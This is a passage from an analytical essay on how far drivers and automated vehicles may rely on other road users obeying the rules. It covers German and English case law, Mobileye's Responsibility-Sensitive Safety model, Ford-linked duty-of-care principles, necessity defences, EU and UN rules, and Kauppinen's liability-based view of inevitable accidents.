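German drivers may place less trust in children, older people and people who need help than in other road users. *Erhöhte Sorgfaltspflicht des PKW-Fahrers gegenüber Kindern bei Gefahrenzeichen*, a case report from the DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's public accident insurers, covers a 1993 BGH judgment on the road sign that warns of children. A driver who passes the sign must expect children to run into the road, in principle at any hour, and must be ready to brake and slow down if necessary. Without some warning, a driver may still rely on an older child. The DGUV also reports a ruling that a driver on a country road could assume that a child of eleven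 and a half would check for traffic before crossing. The driver had seen no sign of particular danger, such as children playing at the roadside.

English law gives drivers less to rely on. In *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949), Annie Upson was crossing Baker Street at a light-controlled crossing, against the lights. She walked in front of a taxi that had stopped with its wheels just on the crossing, and a bus passing on the taxi's other side with a green light hit her. The taxi had hidden her and the bus driver from each other. A regulation required drivers approaching a crossing to go slowly enough to stop unless they could see that nobody was on it. According to *L.T.E. Loses Lords Appeal on Crossings*, in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, a green light was usually understood to give drivers an unqualified right to proceed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court,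 held that the regulation applied at light-controlled crossings too and that the driver had been negligent.

The Spectator (1950) mocked what was evidently the same decision, describing a bus at 15 mph and a pedestrian who appeared nine feet in front of it. A bus at that speed covers nine feet in about 0.4 seconds, so the driver could not have stopped once she came into view. He made his mistake earlier, when he approached a crossing he could not see at a speed that was safe only if nobody was on it.

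Lord Uthwatt, one of the judges, rejected the reliance principle in general terms. *Vulnerable road users*, a guide from 39 Essex Chambers, a set of London barristers, quotes his reply to the suggestion that drivers may assume other people will take reasonable care: "It is common experience that many do not." He thought drivers should allow for the common kinds of folly, though he did not expect them to foresee every kind.

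*Upson* is weaker authority on rule-breakers than it appears. Lord du Parcq pointed out that the pedestrian had broken no legal rule by crossing when she did, because the law did not oblige pedestrians to obey the signal. The decision also rested largely on the regulation on crossings. Even so, Commercial Motor reported that the Master of the Rolls dissented in the Court of Appeal, siding with the driver because the lights were against the pedestrian and the driver had done everything possible to avoid her. A decade later, after a High Court ruling in *Lang v London Transport Executive*, Commercial Motor's *Safety Run Wild* (1959) complained that making drivers anticipate other people's folly would bring main-road traffic to a halt.

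The English and German courts disagree mainly about what a driver must expect before anyone has visibly done anything wrong. Once someone has, their standards are similar. Cooper, in *RTA*, a review of English cases for solicitors, explains that the standard of care is especially high once a pedestrian or rider behaves in a way that warns a motorist they may suddenly move into danger. The BGH expected the driver on the bridge to respond to a similar warning.

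### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the most exact version of the reliance principle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from steering into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash, and present RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the model to a contract in which each road user must respect certain constraints and may rely on everyone else to do the same.

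The model formalises five rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way, because it is for others to give.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the rear car has to leave enough room for a bad but reasonable case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond, and in the meantime it may even be speeding up. The safe distance is then

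*d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B*

where *v* is the speed of the rear car, *u* the speed of the front car and *ρ* the response time. The rear car accelerates at *a* at most during the response time and then brakes at *b* at least, while *B* is the hardest braking it must expect from the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. In half a second, the rear car travels 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore

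10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

This figure depends heavily on what the rear car may assume. If it had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it could no longer subtract the 25 m, and the gap would have to be about 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think such caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to help choose the values. Hasuo's example uses a response time of 0.3 s with the same acceleration and braking, which would reduce the gap to about 34 m.

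When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than *B*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that, if the cars start a safe distance apart and follow these rules, the rear car will never hit the front one. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room to complete its response, which ends with the gap safe again or the rear car stopped. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone responded properly.

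The duties can be verified partly because they are simple. The proof works because each car can deal with its neighbours one at a time. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour while braking for another.

Under the model, anyone who fails to make the proper response is responsible for the resulting accident. If two road users who can see each other collide, at least one of them must have failed, so someone is always responsible. Responsibility is less clear when an obstacle is hidden. Suppose one car follows another at a safe distance, and the leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that the follower could not see. If the follower hits that vehicle, the follower is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from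 whatever lay ahead. The leader drove badly but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether it can be blamed.

Hasuo concludes that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it respects the five rules. Manufacturers would want this boundary because they currently face liabilities they cannot predict. It would also let them sort their crash statistics by fault. But Hasuo notes that the rules are informal, so the argument that a proper response satisfies them is less rigorous than the proof that it avoids a collision. A court would also not have to adopt the model's definition of responsibility.

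### Why right of way is not enough even in RSS

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that whoever had the red light is to blame. In their model, if a car is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red, a car approaching on green with enough room to stop must brake for it.

They apply the same idea to a pedestrian waiting at a red signal. The car may assume that the person will stay on the pavement, so it can drive past at normal speed. If the person steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake. If the person steps out when the car is closer than that, and the car hits them as a result, the car is not responsible.

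In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead. With the acceleration and braking values from the two-car example and a response time of 0.5 s, the car's safe distance from a stationary obstacle is about 35 m. The pedestrian is beyond that, so the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or harder. A car limited to 3 m/s² for its passengers' comfort would not make the proper response and would be responsible for the injury.

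With a response time of one second, however, the safe distance grows to about 46 m, and the pedestrian has stepped out within it. Under the basic rule, the slower-reacting car would not be responsible for a collision, even though braking at 7 m/s² would still save the pedestrian. It would be odd for a slower response time to excuse a car from responsibility for more collisions.

The fifth rule prevents this by giving the car an extra duty when another road user has failed to respond properly. The car must look for an evasive manoeuvre that would avoid the collision if that person carried on as they were. The manoeuvre must respect the car's duties to everyone else and stay within set limits on acceleration and braking. Braking at 7 m/s² is within the 8 m/s² limit, so the car must do it. Because the manoeuvre is part of the proper response, a car that could have made it but did not is responsible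 for the accident.

The model is less protective in other ways. Under it, a car does not "cause" a second accident as long as it meets its own duties to other road users. A lorry following a car must leave room for it to brake at 8 m/s², so the car may brake that hard even if the lorry is plainly too close and a gentler stop would also save the pedestrian.

RSS also lets a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not dash out. On the facts of *Upson*, this could allow the car to pass the taxi faster than the House of Lords would have permitted. The model's assumptions about hidden road users can vary by location, so regulators could require more cautious ones at crossings.

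### What became of the model

The Chinese technology company Baidu announced in 2018 that it would build RSS into Apollo, its self-driving platform, and Mobileye has kept the model in its own driving systems. RSS has influenced standards less directly. Hasuo singles out the work on IEEE 2846, which the engineering body IEEE published in 2022. This standard covers the assumptions that safety models for automated driving make about other road users. Developers who follow it consider what behaviour they can reasonably expect from others, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but they do not have to use RSS or adopt its test of responsibility.

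This part of the model is worth keeping, because developers of any self-driving car have to make such assumptions, and a published list lets regulators and the public debate them. Responsibility for a crash depends on local law and on facts that may have nothing to do with distances and speeds.

### Planning on compliance and ignoring a breach

The arguments from reliance are good reasons to plan on other people's compliance. A self-driving car has to predict what people on the pavement will do before anyone steps out, and it can reasonably start by assuming they will obey the law, if it makes allowances for children, crossings and common mistakes. But a prediction is useful only until the evidence contradicts it. Once the car has detected a pedestrian in its path, its earlier expectation that they would wait gives it no reason to keep going.

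One possible argument for ignoring a visible breach is that people will stop obeying signals if cars always brake for them, which would eventually undermine the predictability that everyone depends on. This argument rests on a claim about how pedestrians behave, and the value of predictable traffic does not show that the claim is true.

The appeal to public authority gives the car's operator little support. Many legislatures have required drivers to take due care around pedestrians who are breaking the rules, so a company that ignores such pedestrians replaces the public decision with its own. The appeal to fair notice doesn't help much either, because a red signal warns pedestrians that drivers may not be expecting them, but not that a driver who has seen them and could easily stop may choose not to.

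Engineers need rules they can check, which is a serious objection to a vague instruction to "be careful". RSS addresses much of this objection by defining the duty to evade in the same mathematical terms as the safe distance. The guarantee for evasion is weaker because the car plans its manoeuvre on the assumption that the pedestrian will keep moving as they are now, and the plan can fail if the pedestrian panics and turns back. This is a reason for the car to keep updating its plan, but it doesn't justify failing to plan an evasive manoeuvre at all.

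The worry about ranking people is a reason for a car to brake equally hard for anyone in its path. If it braked more gently for rule-breakers, it would first have to judge who counts as one, and it might well give someone fleeing an attacker the same reduced protection as someone running for a bus.

The case for sticking to the rules is stronger when protecting one person would mean breaking a rule that others rely on, for example by swerving into an oncoming lane. It is also stronger when the alternative is to make cars crawl past every pavement in case somebody steps out. A purchasing agent can similarly assume that a supplier stores its solvent safely, without asking for photographs of every warehouse. But if it reads in an email that the solvent is next to a heater, it can no longer rely on that assumption, and the fact that its own side has kept the contract does not justify failing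 to tell the site manager.

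## The view that care is still owed to the person who broke the rule

Some engineers who look to the law for guidance conclude that a driver still has duties after someone else breaks a rule. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that his work with Ford began with a company policy of always following the law. The team wanted to know whether the policy applied to automated driving, and whether it could ever be right for a car to break a traffic rule. D'Amato and colleagues set out their answers first as principles for the car's behaviour and then as requirements for its motion planner.

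### Driving as a social contract

In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement, often imaginary, that explains why people have duties to each other under shared rules. D'Amato and colleagues think that drivers already live under one and that legislatures and courts have written its terms. These terms come from the traffic code, court decisions, jury instructions, the duty of care, and doctrines for resolving conflicts between rules.

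California's jury instructions describe duties that go beyond the vehicle code. Drivers must use reasonable care, keep a lookout, and control their speed and movement. The instructions also cite a 1959 appeal decision that ordinary care includes swerving as well as braking, if swerving would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision.

Under traffic law, drivers owe due care even to pedestrians who break the rules, and courts have found that they owe similar care to other road users. Drivers do not owe this care in exchange for the other person's obedience, so the word "contract" can mislead here. In commerce, a serious breach by one side often releases the other, and on that model a pedestrian who crossed on red would lose any claim to the car's care.

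D'Amato and colleagues also want automated cars to follow explicit traffic rules more strictly than people do. If the cars obey the rules, legislators can change how the cars drive by changing the rules, which keeps the cars under some public control. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes rejected "naturalistic driving", the idea that an automated car should speed when the humans around it do. Strict compliance may make these cars slower than human drivers who bend the rules. If a developer thinks a rule slows traffic without making anyone safer, it should raise this with regulators instead of letting its software choose which laws to follow.

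In a conference talk, *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes (2023) used the same contract to define how safe an automated car has to be. He argued that society has already set the standard by requiring human drivers to act reasonably, keep a lookout and control their vehicles. A car with very few crashes per mile could still fall short of this standard if it braked too softly for a jaywalker.

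### Four principles

D'Amato and colleagues number their principles from zero:

- Principle 0: The car keeps a strict duty of care to every road user. It may not breach the duty it owes to one person in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- Principle 1: The car sets aside a specific traffic rule when it must do so to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, and following the rule would do more harm. Breaking the rule must not breach the duty of care to anyone else.
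- Principle 2A: In all other cases, the car obeys explicit traffic rules.
- Principle 2B: Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may read it in a way that helps traffic move, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

Under Principle 1, a car could briefly exceed the speed limit to get out of another vehicle's way if braking would not prevent the crash, but under Principle 2A it could not speed just to finish a lane change sooner. Principle 2B deals with wording such as "practicable" or "when safe to do so". If the code lets drivers cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked van as an obstruction and pass it when the way is clear.

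Principle 0 is enough to cover the case of a pedestrian who steps out against a red light 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car can stop in its own lane by braking hard, so it doesn't need to break any rule. None of the principles includes the pedestrian's red light as a reason for the car to do less to avoid a collision.

Harm in Principle 1 means a collision of any severity, so the planner does not have to estimate how badly each person would be hurt. D'Amato and colleagues wanted to avoid such estimates because cars cannot make them reliably, and because a car programmed to minimise injuries might choose to hit a cyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, since the helmeted cyclist is more likely to survive.

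### Three envelopes around the car

To turn the principles into software, D'Amato and colleagues define three nested regions around the car. The outermost is the ride comfort envelope. If another road user does something unexpected within it, the car may have to brake or steer in a way passengers find unpleasant. A manufacturer can set this boundary to suit its brand's driving style.

The duty of care envelope lies inside this region. It is the smallest distance from another road user that still counts as reasonable care, and it depends on what the car can physically do, what other people can reasonably be expected to do, and the traffic code. It is larger at higher speeds and on slippery roads, and may be larger for a pedestrian than for another vehicle. The innermost region is the collision envelope, the car's outline plus a margin for sensor error.

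The car at 50 km/h roughly illustrates the first two envelopes. It stops in 46 m with comfortable braking and 28 m with hard braking, so if braking alone set the boundaries, the pedestrian at 40 m would be inside the comfort envelope but outside the duty of care envelope. On a wet road where the car could brake at only 4 m/s², the duty of care boundary would move out to 38 m, and the pedestrian would be only 2 m outside it.

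The planner normally searches for a path that keeps everyone outside the comfort envelope, respects the duty of care to all and obeys the code. If it cannot find one, it drops the comfort requirement first. For the pedestrian at 40 m, this means a hard stop, and the calculation does not use the colour of the signal.

Sometimes another road user enters the duty of care envelope but no collision is likely, as when a driver cuts in too closely. The planner first tries to restore the proper distance from everyone at once. If it can't, it keeps its distance from everyone else, follows the code, and within a reasonable time restores the gap to the car that cut in.

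When it predicts a collision, the planner works through these options in order:

1. Avoid the collision, keep the full duty of care distance from everyone, and obey the code.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but come closer than that distance to the person or object in the way.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking the code, while still keeping the full distance from everyone else.
4. Brake and steer as hard as possible to lessen the collision, again while keeping the full distance from everyone else.

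The second option still protects the pedestrian, because it allows a near miss only where the alternative is a hit. The third also requires the car to predict that it will be back within the code, or in some other safe state, by the end of the planned path. A planner typically looks about ten seconds ahead, so without this condition it might choose a path that only delayed a crash until after those ten seconds.

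D'Amato and colleagues call whatever is in the way the "imminent hazard". It could be a rule-breaker, an animal, a fallen load, or somebody endangered by the car's own mistake. The planner treats them alike, so it does not have to determine whether a person in the road is running to catch a bus or fleeing an attacker. If a sensor fails during the emergency, the planner has to treat the hazard as still present.

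A larger duty of care envelope is not always safer. Suppose the car could avoid a pedestrian only by passing 1 m from a vehicle in the next lane. A planner with a 0.8 m boundary would accept the manoeuvre, but one with a 1.5 m boundary would reject it and hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues cite this kind of loss of options as a reason for caution about larger margins such as those in RSS, which exceed what the law requires because they aim to guarantee that no collision occurs.

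### The double yellow line

D'Amato and colleagues consider two versions of a case in which a pedestrian suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line. In both, the car would hit the pedestrian if it stayed in its lane, even braking as hard as it could.

In the first version, the oncoming lane is empty, so the car should cross the line, go round the pedestrian and return to its lane. Steering can avoid a collision even when the car is too close to stop. If the pedestrian is 25 m away, the car has about 11 m left after its one-second delay. It cannot stop in that distance, but at 50 km/h it takes 0.8 seconds to cover it. Accelerating sideways at 7 m/s² for that long would move the car about 2.2 m, enough to clear someone standing in the middle of the lane. A real car would move somewhat less, because its tyres take a moment to build up sideways force.

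In the second version, a car is coming the other way. Crossing the line would now bring that car inside the duty of care envelope, so the automated car has to stay in its lane, even though it will hit the pedestrian. It must still brake fully and steer within the lane as far as that helps. With the pedestrian 25 m away, hard braking slows the car from 50 to 22 km/h before the impact, which removes about four-fifths of its kinetic energy.

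Gerdes gave Stanford HAI two reasons why the car should not swerve. People who follow the rules expect to travel safely, and it is hard to justify injuring one of them to resolve a conflict they had no part in. The car also can't determine how the oncoming driver will react or how badly anyone will be hurt, so there is no sound basis for assuming that swerving would do less harm.

He described the approach as resolving the conflict with the person who created it. The planner's rules are fairer than this description suggests, because they do not depend on who created the conflict. If an attacker pushes someone into the road, the victim did not create the conflict, but the car must still do everything it can for them short of endangering the oncoming driver.

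### When necessity excuses breaking a rule

Necessity is a legal defence for someone who admits breaking the law but argues that they had no other reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. Some American states have written it into their criminal codes, and in others it comes from court decisions. D'Amato and colleagues quote a Californian judge who thought that no citizen had to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The case, *People v. Morris* (1987), was about reckless driving on the way to a hospital.

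Florida's standard jury instructions set six conditions:

1. The defendant reasonably believed that there was a danger or emergency, and had not intentionally caused it.
2. It threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else.
3. The threat was real and imminent.
4. The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by committing the offence.
5. The defendant committed the offence in order to avoid it.
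6. The harm avoided outweighed the harm done.

A driver who crosses an empty oncoming lane to avoid the pedestrian at 25 m should meet all six conditions. If the pedestrian is 40 m away, the driver could have braked instead, so the fourth condition fails. The sixth is easy to meet when the only harm is crossing a line, but much harder when the driver swerves into a space they cannot see. D'Amato and colleagues point out that a court may find negligence instead of necessity in that case.

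The first condition concerns a defendant who created the danger. Suppose an automated car takes a bend too fast and can avoid a cyclist only by crossing the line. A court might deny its operator the defence, depending on the state and on how the car came to be speeding. D'Amato and colleagues argue that the car should still cross the line. Who caused the emergency affects who should be held responsible afterwards, but it does not justify hitting the cyclist.

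This argument leaves open whether the cyclist's own fault matters. People usually think that causing a danger adds to one's duties, and someone could hold that it also reduces what one may ask of others. But the argument shows that a company cannot decide how its car should act in an emergency just by asking which defences it would have in court.

Principle 1 is narrower than the necessity defence it is based on, because it applies only to imminent collisions. Necessity may justify speeding to get a badly injured passenger to hospital, but Principle 2A would still require the car to keep to the speed limit.

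The conditions are also a sensible test for software agents. If a purchasing agent learns that a supplier keeps solvent next to a heater, but it isn't allowed to email anyone outside the company, it should usually ask its principal (the company it acts for) to pass on the warning, which is a reasonable alternative to breaking the rule. The case for breaking the rule becomes serious only if a fire is imminent and nobody with authority can respond in time.

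### Europe and later rules

Experts advising the European Commission took a similar position in 2020. They described traffic rules as a means to road safety and recommended looking for situations in which following a rule makes the road more dangerous. Authorities could then change the rule, have the car hand control to a human, or let the car break the rule if it can explain why. In the last case, the courts would decide whether breaking the rule was justified. The experts did not accept comfort or efficiency as a justification, but they did consider cases with no imminent collision, such as mounting a kerb to let an emergency vehicle through.

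Handing control to the human driver will rarely help a pedestrian who has just stepped out. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, cites a simulator experiment in which drivers who had been riding in an automated car got seven seconds' warning of a stopped vehicle. They still swerved and braked too much and failed to check their blind spots. A car at 50 km/h would reach a pedestrian 40 m away in under three seconds.

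Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), who included three of the Commission's experts, followed up the recommendation in *Ethics of automated vehicles*. They looked at speeding and mounting the pavement, using published answers to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales and informal conversations with experts. British law already excuses driving on a footpath to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. Most respondents thought that an automated car could mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A minority would never allow it, because of the danger to children and to disabled or elderly people who might not get out of the way.

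Respondents also disagreed about speeding. Some could not think of any good reason for it, and argued that a driver who needs to speed to complete a manoeuvre should not have started it. Others would allow a few seconds above the limit to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived. The Ford principles would permit this if a collision were imminent and braking could not prevent it, even if the car had been wrong to overtake.

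Regulators have since begun to write both duties into law. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require the vehicles to obey the traffic rules of the country they are in and to give the highest priority to protecting human life. They must brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions, and may not prioritise the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside it. A vehicle must also record when it begins and ends an intentional lane crossing shortly before an emergency manoeuvre or a crash, so that investigators can check what it did.

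Under these rules, vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers are also limited to accelerating or braking at 2.4 m/s² in ordinary driving, though emergencies may justify more. A shuttle that kept to this limit would take 54 m to stop from 50 km/h with a one-second delay. Braking at 7 m/s² would protect a pedestrian 40 m away but could throw the standing passengers to the floor, which is more than a trivial burden. Braking at just under 3.7 m/s² would stop the shuttle just as it reached the pedestrian, so its planner should brake a little harder than that, but not necessarily as hard as it can.

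UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's commentary on the draft, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The draft also requires the system to respond to relevant objects and events and to try to reduce the severity of a collision that the car cannot avoid, though it sets no numerical standard for either. A manufacturer's argument that a jaywalker caused the collision would be difficult to reconcile with these two requirements.

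Researchers have worked on encoding exceptions to traffic rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, describes a system by Manas and Paschke that attaches layers of exceptions to each base rule. A base rule might forbid crossing a solid line, while an exception might allow a car to cross it cautiously to pass a stalled vehicle. If the car breaks a rule to avoid an accident, it logs the exception it relied on. Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) also strongly emphasized reducing risk, and the study concludes that society expects cars to avoid harm even if this occasionally means breaking the letter of the law.

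### Small risks to other people

Principle 0 appears to forbid imposing even a tiny risk on a third party to save somebody's life. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 80 km/h on a country road when a pedestrian steps out 45 m ahead. If it brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay, it will hit the pedestrian at about 48 km/h, which could well be fatal. It has time to steer round them through the oncoming lane, where another car is approaching at the same speed from 160 m away. If the manoeuvre takes three seconds, the two cars will be about 27 m apart when the automated car gets back into its lane.

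The oncoming driver will probably only be frightened, but might panic and crash. If the chance of a crash is one in a thousand, and the pedestrian is almost certain to be hit otherwise, refusing to swerve looks like a terrible choice.

One reply is that a duty of care permits imposing some risk. The envelope reflects what reasonable drivers can be expected to do, and a reasonable driver who sees a car dodging a pedestrian 160 m ahead will slow down. If the designers draw the boundary with this in mind, the swerve may not breach it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the envelope. D'Amato and colleagues warn against excessive margins, which suggests that they would not want the envelope to block every swerve with a car in sight.

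This reply does not cover every case, because wherever the boundary lies, some risks just inside it will be small compared with the danger to the pedestrian. For these cases, D'Amato and colleagues appeal to rights, citing the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who borrowed Ronald Dworkin's phrase "rights trump utility" to argue that one may not violate a person's rights just to produce a better overall result. That is a strong reason not to swerve into the oncoming car, but a weaker reason not to expose its driver to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash. A right not to be struck is different from a right never to be put at risk, and every driver puts others at some risk, often for minor errands.

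Gerdes's point about uncertainty also has limits. Even when a car cannot predict whether a pedestrian or an oncoming driver would suffer worse injuries, it can sometimes predict that one collision is almost certain and the other very unlikely. Its planner already has to predict collisions to apply Principle 1.

The principle is also stricter than the legal defence it draws on. Florida's sixth condition weighs the harm avoided against the harm caused, which discourages drivers from endangering others but does not forbid all such risks. A better rule would keep the ban on serious risks to third parties and allow slight ones when they are the only way to save a life. This rule would be less simple, because someone would have to decide what counts as slight. Regulators would be better placed to do that than each manufacturer.

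Goodall describes a case that raises a different problem for the ban. An automated car has stopped at a crosswalk for a pedestrian who is crossing, and a distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 mph. The automated car could escape by pulling into the empty next lane, but then the distracted driver might hit the pedestrian. If the automated car stays where it is, its passenger may get whiplash, but the pedestrian will probably be safe.

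On a literal reading of the planner's rules, the car should move. The new path avoids the collision and may keep the proper distance from the pedestrian, who is in danger from a different vehicle. Yet D'Amato and colleagues say they want to contain crashes by keeping new people out of them, and pulling away would bring the pedestrian into this one. The rules cover the danger the car itself poses to others, but not the danger it exposes them to by getting out of the way. They would need another clause to cover this, specifying how much risk a passenger should accept for a stranger.

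Braking for a pedestrian can also endanger someone behind. Reed and colleagues cite later work by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stopped at junctions. If a lorry is following too closely, braking hard may spare the pedestrian but cause a rear-end collision, and the principles do not rank these two risks. The planner can often avoid choosing between them by braking only as hard as it must to spare the pedestrian.

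These difficulties do not arise when the pedestrian is on a road with no other traffic. The ban limits what the car may do to other people to protect the pedestrian, so it is no reason to brake gently when braking hard would endanger nobody else.

### If the law is a poor guide

D'Amato and colleagues say that under social contract theory, ethics requires only the duties the law defines. Their view therefore depends on how good the law is. If a legislature repealed the duty of care towards pedestrians who cross illegally, a car that drove into one without braking would do nothing unethical under this theory. Few people would accept that, so the law can't be the only reason to brake.

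The problem also arises under real laws. American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, but Goodall notes that many countries in Europe and Latin America punish people who fail to help. If law defined the whole of ethics, leaving someone to drown would be wrong in some of these countries and permissible in Virginia. Goodall also reports that many writers consider the American rule a defect in the law, a criticism that would make no sense if people had no duty beyond what the law requires.

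A defender can fall back on the more modest claim that the law is the best available evidence of what drivers owe each other. Courts have long experience with real collisions, and an engineering team that ignored it in favour of its own moral theory would probably do worse. On this reading, a change in the law would be a reason to reconsider a particular duty, though a bad law would not make a bad action right.

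The modest claim also fits the rest of the paper better. D'Amato and colleagues rely on an ethical judgement that goes beyond the legal one when they argue that a car should avoid harm even if it created the danger and has lost the necessity defence. They also say their principles are compatible with a virtue ethics that puts care for others above the letter of the law.

Reed and colleagues doubt that existing law is a sufficient guide for cars, because traffic rules rely on drivers to use discretion and no list of exceptions or set of training examples could cover every situation. They propose that legislators, after consulting the public, adopt "ethical goal functions", mathematical statements of how much different outcomes matter, which the car's software would use to choose between actions. D'Amato and colleagues, by contrast, think engineers can translate the existing duties without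 new laws.

A goal function would give manufacturers clearer instructions, but the quality of those instructions would still depend on who wrote them. Public consultation does not guarantee good ones. D'Amato and colleagues point out that American participants in the Moral Machine, an online MIT experiment about unavoidable crashes, tended to prefer that the victims be elderly, obese or people with criminal records. The European Union's rules forbid vehicles to weigh people's lives by personal characteristics, and a legislature would need to place a similar limit on any goal function.

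For cars, the dispute over where the duty of care comes from has little practical effect, because the law already requires drivers to take care around people who break the rules. It matters more where no law covers the situation. If duties come only from the law, the purchasing agent that has read about the solvent and the heater can probably file the email and do nothing more. If traffic law reflects a more general reason to prevent serious harm to people when doing so takes almost no effort, that reason also applies to the people in the warehouse, and the agent should send the message.

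## The view that whoever created the danger should bear it

When a car can avoid a careless pedestrian only by swerving into an oncoming vehicle, the Ford principles require it to stay in its lane because it owes the oncoming driver a duty of care. Kauppinen reaches the same conclusion, but because the pedestrian is responsible for someone having to be hurt. On his view, fault affects what the car should do in the emergency as well as who should pay afterwards.

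### Two groups of runners

Kauppinen builds his argument on a pair of cases. In *Reckless*, Tom, Dick and Harry race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck, too close for her to stop. A wall blocks the left side of the street, so she can avoid them only by driving onto the footpath on the right, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer at Sven, even though that would endanger one person instead of three. The three chose to run without looking, and Sven should not be put at risk for their fun.

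In Lost Runners, Abe, Ben and Constantine are running the Stockholm marathon on a course closed to traffic. Misleading signs send them the wrong way, and they jump over a barrier in front of Billy's car. Billy cannot stop and can avoid them only by steering at Ned, who is walking back from lunch. This time Kauppinen thinks Billy should steer at Ned to spare the three runners.

The students and the marathon runners move in almost the same way, and both groups cause the danger. But the students could have known that running into a street without looking might force a driver into such a choice, while the marathon runners had excellent reason to think there were no cars. The marathon runners therefore have as strong a claim to safety as Ned, so the driver should save the greater number. If the students had been fleeing a terrorist attack, they would have kept their claim too.

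Kauppinen supports the contrast by asking what the people in danger could do for themselves. If Ricky steered at Sven, Sven could use a shield to deflect the truck back towards the three students, but they could not deflect it towards him. Ned could not deflect Billy's car towards the marathon runners.

The verdict on Sven is easier to accept than the verdict on Ned. Someone can agree that the students' recklessness counts against them and still think that a driver may not run down a man on a footpath to save three others, even if those three are blameless.

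### From responsibility to a duty

Kauppinen starts from the view that a driver should minimise expected harm, ignoring harms too small to compete with the most serious ones. A driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or start a rockslide that destroys a thousand parked cars should start the rockslide. This default no longer applies when somebody is at least minimally responsible for the situation, because they acted voluntarily, could have known of the risk and had a reasonable alternative. Someone pushed into the road by an attacker is not responsible, since they did not act voluntarily. The risk must be more than negligible, but even a very small chance counts if the harm would be large enough, as with a nuclear meltdown.

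Kauppinen then defines a person as liable to harm in an inevitable accident if and only if they are at least minimally responsible for a situation in which someone must suffer harm or a risk of it, and that risk can be shifted to them. Liability here means only that harming the person would not violate their rights.

Under a further principle, anyone who can shift a risk from a non-liable person to a liable one must presumptively do so, ideally in a way that reflects how liable that person is, and must not shift it in the other direction. The duty is presumptive because other considerations can outweigh it. For example, a parent might not have to steer towards their own reckless child.

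This duty takes precedence over minimising harm, and it can require a car to leave its lane. In a case Kauppinen calls Pushers, two people shove a third in front of a car after a perceived insult. He thinks the driver must steer at the two pushers if possible, even though that endangers more people. The Ford planner would not do this, because it owes the pushers a duty of care as well.

### Self-defence and two kinds of luck

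Kauppinen takes inspiration from the philosopher Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence. McMahan was dissatisfied with Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that people can be liable to defensive harm for threatening someone's rights even if they are not responsible for the threat. That would include a man pushed off a cliff towards you, or a person who turns on a bathroom light without knowing that a terrorist has wired the switch to a bomb. In McMahan's view, liability depends instead on moral responsibility for a threat of unjust harm, through an action that there was in fact sufficient reason not to perform.

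A person can be liable on this view without bad intent. McMahan thinks that even a careful motorist whose well-kept car goes out of control is liable, because the motorist chose an activity that imposes risks. The motorist's liability is low, though, which affects how people should share the harm. Suppose a pedestrian in the car's path could save herself either by killing the motorist or by diverting the car into a tree, which would make him lose a leg. Kauppinen says she should divert the car, even if she would lose a finger as a result.

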